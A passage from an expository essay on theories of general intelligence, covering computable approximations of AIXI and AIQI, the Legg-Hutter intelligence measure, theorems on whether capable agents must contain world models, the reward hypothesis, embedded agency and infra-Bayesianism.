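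The agent has learned the value of each action for someone who then plays like the recorded player. An agent with a model of the game could work out that it should press button 1 throughout. When AIQI generates its own experience, it estimates the value of actions under its own behaviour, and the estimates improve as that behaviour improves, so the optimality theorem applies only in that case.

### Computable approximations

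Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each of them t steps of computation per action. Each program must output an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl accepts only programs for which it finds a proof that the estimate is never too high. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. With l = 100, it may have to run more than 10³⁰ programs before each action. Leike also found that for some universal priors, no program is ever accepted, however long AIXItl searches for proofs. This weakness is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

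MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, was designed to run on real computers. It makes two substitutions:

- Instead of all programs, it averages over all suffix trees up to a fixed depth, using a method called context tree weighting. For a depth of 32 bits, the number of trees has more than 600 million digits, but the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth.
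- Instead of planning exactly, it simulates a limited number of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

The first substitution gives up most of AIXI's generality. An agent with trees of depth 32 ignores everything before the last 32 bits, so it can't remember the light if the corridor is long enough. Within this limit, the agent learned small tasks well, such as the 4-by-4 grid and Pocman.

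Kim and Lee built a version of AIQI that uses the same context trees to predict returns, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three tasks from the 2011 paper:

| Task | What makes it hard | Horizon | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random | 4 steps | 32 bits |
| Kuhn poker | A three-card game in which the opponent's card is hidden | 2 steps | 42 bits |
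| 4-by-4 grid | The agent must find one of 16 cells | 12 steps | 96 bits |

AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three tasks for the same computing time, averaged over eight runs each. It chooses each action much faster because it doesn't simulate futures, so it can gather more experience. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, against 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. The comparison favours AIQI somewhat, because Kim and Lee reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations for the grid to 40 per action to save time. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

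The experiments don't test the optimality theorem. The agent used 9 or 13 possible returns and set N equal to H, which leaves out the extra steps that the proof needs. It also began with almost entirely random actions and reduced their share over time to about 1%. The results suggest that using context trees to predict returns takes less computation than using them to plan, at least in worlds this small.

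Fifteen years after MC-AIXI-CTW, algorithms that approximate universal agents are still tested on problems of about the same size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls these algorithms "still impractical" but cites them as evidence that such agents improve with more computation and data.

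## What does the gap mean for theories of general intelligence?

No computer can run the agents with the broadest guarantees, and there are almost no guarantees for the agents that work best. Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some define intelligence over all computable environments and treat working agents as approximations to an ideal. Others start from an agent that is much smaller than its world. Still others doubt that such general theorems explain intelligence at all. The disagreement also affects some well-known claims about "general agents", because the proofs of those claims assume a finite MDP.

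### A score over all computable environments

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Simple environments therefore count most. AIXI uses the same weights as its prior, so it has the highest possible score by construction.

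This measure is attractive mainly because it requires no states and no Markov property. Any system that maps histories to actions has a score, however it works inside, and a practical agent counts as a better or worse approximation to AIXI. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype test in 2011 that estimates it by running agents on randomly generated programs.

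The main objection is that K(μ), like AIXI's prior, depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Suppose one environment has a 3-bit program and another has a 10-bit program. An agent that earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second scores 0.125 on this pair, while an agent that does the reverse scores about 0.001. A reference machine that swaps the two program lengths reverses the agents' ranking.

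If changing machines lengthens no program by more than c bits, a score can shrink by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. With c = 7, a score of 0.5 on one machine guarantees a score of at least about 0.004 on the other. But an interpreter for a real programming language takes thousands of bits, which makes the guaranteed score practically zero. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that every computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine.

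These machines are probably contrived, like the bad priors for AIXI. But without a definition of a natural machine, the measure gives a family of rankings and no way to choose among them.

### A small agent in a big world

Benjamin Van Roy and his co-authors start from the agent's limits, and their regret bound for agents with a small memory is one result. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, call the idea "small agent, big world". The agent can't store everything about the world, so it has to take in, keep and discard the right information.

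Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call a similar idea the *big world hypothesis*. According to a summary of a talk by Javed from Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the optimal policy or its values.

The best argument for this approach is that an agent with limited memory can do better by continuing to learn than by settling on a solution, even if its environment doesn't change. In a small MDP, an agent can find the optimal policy and then stop learning. But suppose a delivery robot can remember only ten shortcuts. It works in twenty districts of an unchanging city, a month at a time, and each district has ten useful shortcuts of its own. Any fixed list covers on average a twentieth of the shortcuts useful at the moment, while a robot that keeps replacing its list covers nearly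 all of them after the first few days of each month.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make this criticism of the whole field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They object that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. They also object to treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and would rather study agents that keep adapting. Finally, they want to qualify, rather than reject, the assumption that a reward can express every goal.

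"Never stops learning" is hard to define because a policy can depend on the whole history, so even the robot that replaces its shortcuts follows a single fixed policy. In 2023, David Abel and colleagues handled this by defining continual learning relative to a chosen set of basic behaviours. An agent learns continually if it never stops switching among these behaviours, and a problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents do this. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on which behaviours we call basic.

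Another difficulty is that the researcher usually chooses the agent's limits, such as ten memory slots or a thousand. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead derives the limits from the agent being part of its world. It models the agent as a small automaton running inside a universal computer and shows that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, so the agent is smaller than its world whatever its capacity. It also proposes a goal that rewards an agent for continuing to learn new predictions. In its experiments, deep networks with nonlinear units had trouble continuing to learn.

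Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model with fixed parameters can still learn a new game from its transcript. But those games are short, so the results don't show how such a model would do after years in a world that keeps presenting new material, when its transcript no longer fits in its context window.

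### Do such general theorems explain anything?

In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a stated scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this standard, proving that an agent eventually becomes optimal does little to show how intelligent it is, because the proof doesn't establish how much experience the agent needs.

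The ideal agents are also open to doubt because they are uncomputable and because their behaviour depends on the prior. This dependence on the prior led Leike and Hutter themselves to call AIXI a relative theory.

Defenders of the ideal can reply that the negative theorems, such as those about traps, apply to real agents too. They can add that the ideal has inspired working algorithms, though only for small problems. They can also say that every learner needs prior expectations, so a theory should make that dependence explicit.

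If the last reply is right and language models learn puzzle games quickly mostly because of their prior, an explanation of that speed has to describe the prior and how training produced it. Theorems about arbitrary priors don't do that. The bounded approach doesn't do it yet either, since its regret bounds are far too weak to explain fast learning.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

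One recent theorem might offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the prior or on how the agent learns. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's competence at many goals determines an approximate model of its environment. They conclude that nobody can build a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning a world model.

An agent's bets can reveal the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Someone asks the agent to try a in s 100 times, but its first action must commit it to a bet that the move to s′ will happen either at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, an optimal agent switches from "more" to "at most" when k reaches about 30. By repeating the question for every k, they can infer the probability from the agent's choices alone.

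A competent agent need not be optimal. Suppose that for every goal with up to n successive parts, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The recovered probability then differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. For n = 1, there is no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to know the transition probabilities.

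The theorem has these hypotheses about the environment:

- It is a Markov process with finitely many states.
- The agent observes the state exactly.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other, which excludes traps.

The agent must also act deterministically. These are nearly all the assumptions that fail for a general agent in Hutter's sense. If we treat whole histories as states, no agent can try the same action in the same state twice. Every policy then has zero chance of achieving the goals in the proof, so every policy is trivially optimal for them and we can learn nothing from its choices.

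In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the competence condition is stricter than necessary, but the test environment satisfied every condition on the list.

The universal agent AIQI predicts only returns and still becomes nearly optimal. This is consistent with the theorem, because AIQI maximises one reward signal, while the theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different goals. With a single reward, an agent can safely ignore differences that don't affect its Q-values, as Hutter's state aggregation shows. If AIQI were instructed to pursue a wide enough range of goals in a suitable MDP, its choices would have to encode the transition probabilities too. The theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, and leaves open whether the agent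 plans with it.

### What remains when the state is hidden?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states, which Richens and colleagues left open, and to agents that act at random. Random policies require δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that bets by coin toss always has at least half the best chance of success, but its choice reveals nothing about the environment.

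The extension to hidden states works because the goals have no deadline. After placing its bet, the agent can act at random. In a finite world without traps, it will eventually try action a in state s as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. Only its first choice, the bet, requires knowledge, and that choice depends on the hidden transition probability.

This makes the result weaker than the paper's title suggests. The goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the theorem holds even if all states look identical. But then no agent could learn the transition probabilities from its observations, so it would meet the competence condition only by luck or because a designer had given it those probabilities. If the goals refer to observations instead, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden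 world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes less and reaches a conclusion that suits hidden states better. The agent bets on what it will observe if it takes a given sequence of actions. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. In both cases the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, a relative loss of 75%. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both, so its average relative loss is at least 37.5%, even if it randomises. An agent with a small average loss must therefore usually have different memories after such histories.

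Nayebi states this for finite POMDPs, but the argument carries over to every history-based process because it takes one bet at a time and uses only the probability of an event given the history. The conclusion is modest, though. An agent bets the same way whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance, so these bets don't reveal the probabilities. Recovering them takes further bets against lotteries with known odds. Different hidden mechanisms can also produce the same observations, so low regret doesn't generally identify the mechanism. And since the tasks are predictions, it isn't very surprising that success requires predictive memory.

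*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary goals instead of bets. The agent is in one of several MDPs with the same states but doesn't know which. In the corridor where a light indicates the correct door, there are two MDPs, one for each door. The agent reaches the same view of the doors in both, but the correct action there depends on which MDP it is in. A policy that is nearly optimal in both must therefore have a different memory in each when the agent reaches the doors.

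They also measure how different the memories must be. Suppose the agent always reaches the doors at step 10, choosing the wrong door reduces the reward by 1, and γ = 0.9. If the agent's loss is at most 0.05 in each MDP, the two distributions over memory values must differ by at least 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each candidate world must still be an MDP, and the hidden fact can't change during the episode.

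| Result | Environment | What the agent does well | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Finite MDP, fully observed, no traps | All goals up to a given depth | Its policy encodes the transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | The same, but the state can be hidden | Goals about the hidden states, without deadlines | The same |
| Nayebi | Finite POMDP | Bets on future observations, on average | Its memory usually separates histories that call for opposite confident bets |
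| Yamin and colleagues | One of several MDPs, the agent isn't told which | Goals in all of them | Its memory separates MDPs that need different actions at a shared state |

The strong claim that a general agent must contain a model of how its world works depends on a finite set of recurring states. Without them, we can conclude only that the agent must remember whatever differences its tasks depend on.

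### Can a reward express every goal?

All the agents discussed so far maximise a sum of numerical rewards or pursue goals that someone could score that way. According to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, maximising such a sum covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. Whether the hypothesis is true again depends on what the reward is allowed to be a function of.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied finite MDPs in which the reward can depend on the current state, action and next state, but not on anything earlier. They found goals that no such reward can express. Suppose an agent should take different actions in two states, but either state can get either action. A suitable reward would have to make it optimal to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and also optimal to do the reverse. But in an MDP, the best action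 in a state doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Both actions would then be optimal in both states, so taking action 1 in both would be optimal too. For a similar reason, no such reward can express the goal "always move in the same direction".

Such goals aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks for small environments, and in nearly all of their settings, rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

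These counterexamples show a limit of Markov rewards, not of rewards in general. If the state records what the agent did in the other place, rewarding the agent for doing the opposite expresses the goal. In a history-based process, the reward may depend on the whole past anyway.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what is needed without assuming that the environment is Markov. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. The classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives four conditions under which such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number u(h):

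- **Completeness.** The preference compares every pair of options, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** There are no cycles.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than one between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The increase in u at each step then trivially gives a reward that depends on the past, but computing it can require the complete history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action exists if and only if one more condition holds. Putting the same step t in front of any two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. The agent's values then satisfy u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), where the discount factor γ(t) may vary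 from step to step.

The goal of taking different actions violates the new condition, because changing the first action reverses which second action is preferred. Other goals violate the older conditions. Someone who refuses to compare justice with mercy violates completeness. A limit on average energy use can violate independence, since a lottery may respect the limit even if one of its outcomes breaks it.

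Risk aversion is another hard case. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the agent scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance, it prefers the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward.

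Bowling and colleagues say that a larger state overcomes the problem. It does make the right policy optimal, but it can't reproduce the complete ranking, because no expected sum of rewards can rank a lottery below both of its outcomes. A penalty of three times the variance can produce such a ranking. It makes an even chance of 0 or 2 worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than a certain 0.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues on such grounds against relying on a single number, in reply to a claim by David Silver, Sutton and others that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues restricts the preferences but, unlike the world-model theorem, does not require a finite set of states.

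### An agent inside the world it models

The interaction cycle treats the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange actions and observations, but a real agent is part of its environment. Its computer uses power, other agents can study its program, and copies of it may be running elsewhere.

This creates a problem for any agent that learns by comparing complete models of the world. A complete model would have to include every detail of the agent, so it would be at least as big as the agent. *Embedded World-Models*, from the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The true world is then missing from the agent's hypotheses, so the agent lacks a grain of truth and the usual Bayesian convergence theorems don't apply.

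*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, keeps the Bayesian method but has the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. The agent's hypotheses, called *universes*, generate both, so its choices become evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the consequences. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better. If it instead thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p, its expected reward is 3p for cooperating and 5 − 4p for defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, p = 1, and the agent expects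 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

This way of choosing is called *evidential decision theory*. It is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. *Causal decision theory* counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy.

The paper has three main theoretical results:

- If their hypotheses contain a grain of truth, such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.
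- A class of universes built with a reflective oracle does contain a grain of truth, so these agents can predict each other consistently.
- A prior that favours short programs always treats the agent's policy and its environment as related, since two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two unrelated ones.

None of this requires the Markov property, ergodicity or stationary rules. But the equilibrium is relative to beliefs, and an agent may never test its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. The oracle is also uncomputable. The framework therefore explains how an agent can be in its own hypothesis class if computation is unlimited, but it doesn't cover agents too small to model their world.

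### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesianism*, which lets a hypothesis be incomplete instead of making the class of hypotheses large enough to contain the truth. For each policy, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over what happens, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives, and doesn't specify which one is correct. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

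For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" contains all the distributions with that property, so it is true even though it describes only half of the bits. If the agent predicts 0 for those bits and guesses each of the others by tossing a fair coin that is independent of the bit, it earns 0.75 per bit on average, whatever the process does.

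The worst distribution for a plan may give low reward after one observation and high reward after another. If an agent updated such beliefs by simply forgetting the observations that didn't occur, a different distribution could become the worst, and the agent could abandon a plan that had been the best overall. Kosoy and Appel therefore store with each distribution the probability it gave to what happened and the reward it predicted in the cases that didn't happen. They proved that an agent using this rule has no reason to depart from its original plan.

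The method also covers worlds that respond to an agent's policy and not only to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains $1,000. The hypothesis includes both possible predictions, and gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever proves the predictor wrong:

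| Policy | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case never includes a wrong prediction, so the agent takes only the closed box. It makes this choice without treating its own action as evidence.

There are also theorems about learning. In 2024, Kosoy proved regret bounds for a version of the slot-machine problem in which each machine has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions, and an opponent may pick a different one from the set each time. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a wider class of decision problems. Regret here is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. A hypothesis counts as true if its set always allows for what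 happens, even when the opponent reacts to the whole past, which is a much weaker requirement than a grain of truth.

The guarantee depends on the hypothesis. If the set allows almost anything, the worst-case reward, and therefore the guaranteed reward, is close to zero. The bounds also don't provide an efficient algorithm, and the reinforcement learning problem Appel and Kosoy apply them to again has a finite number of states.
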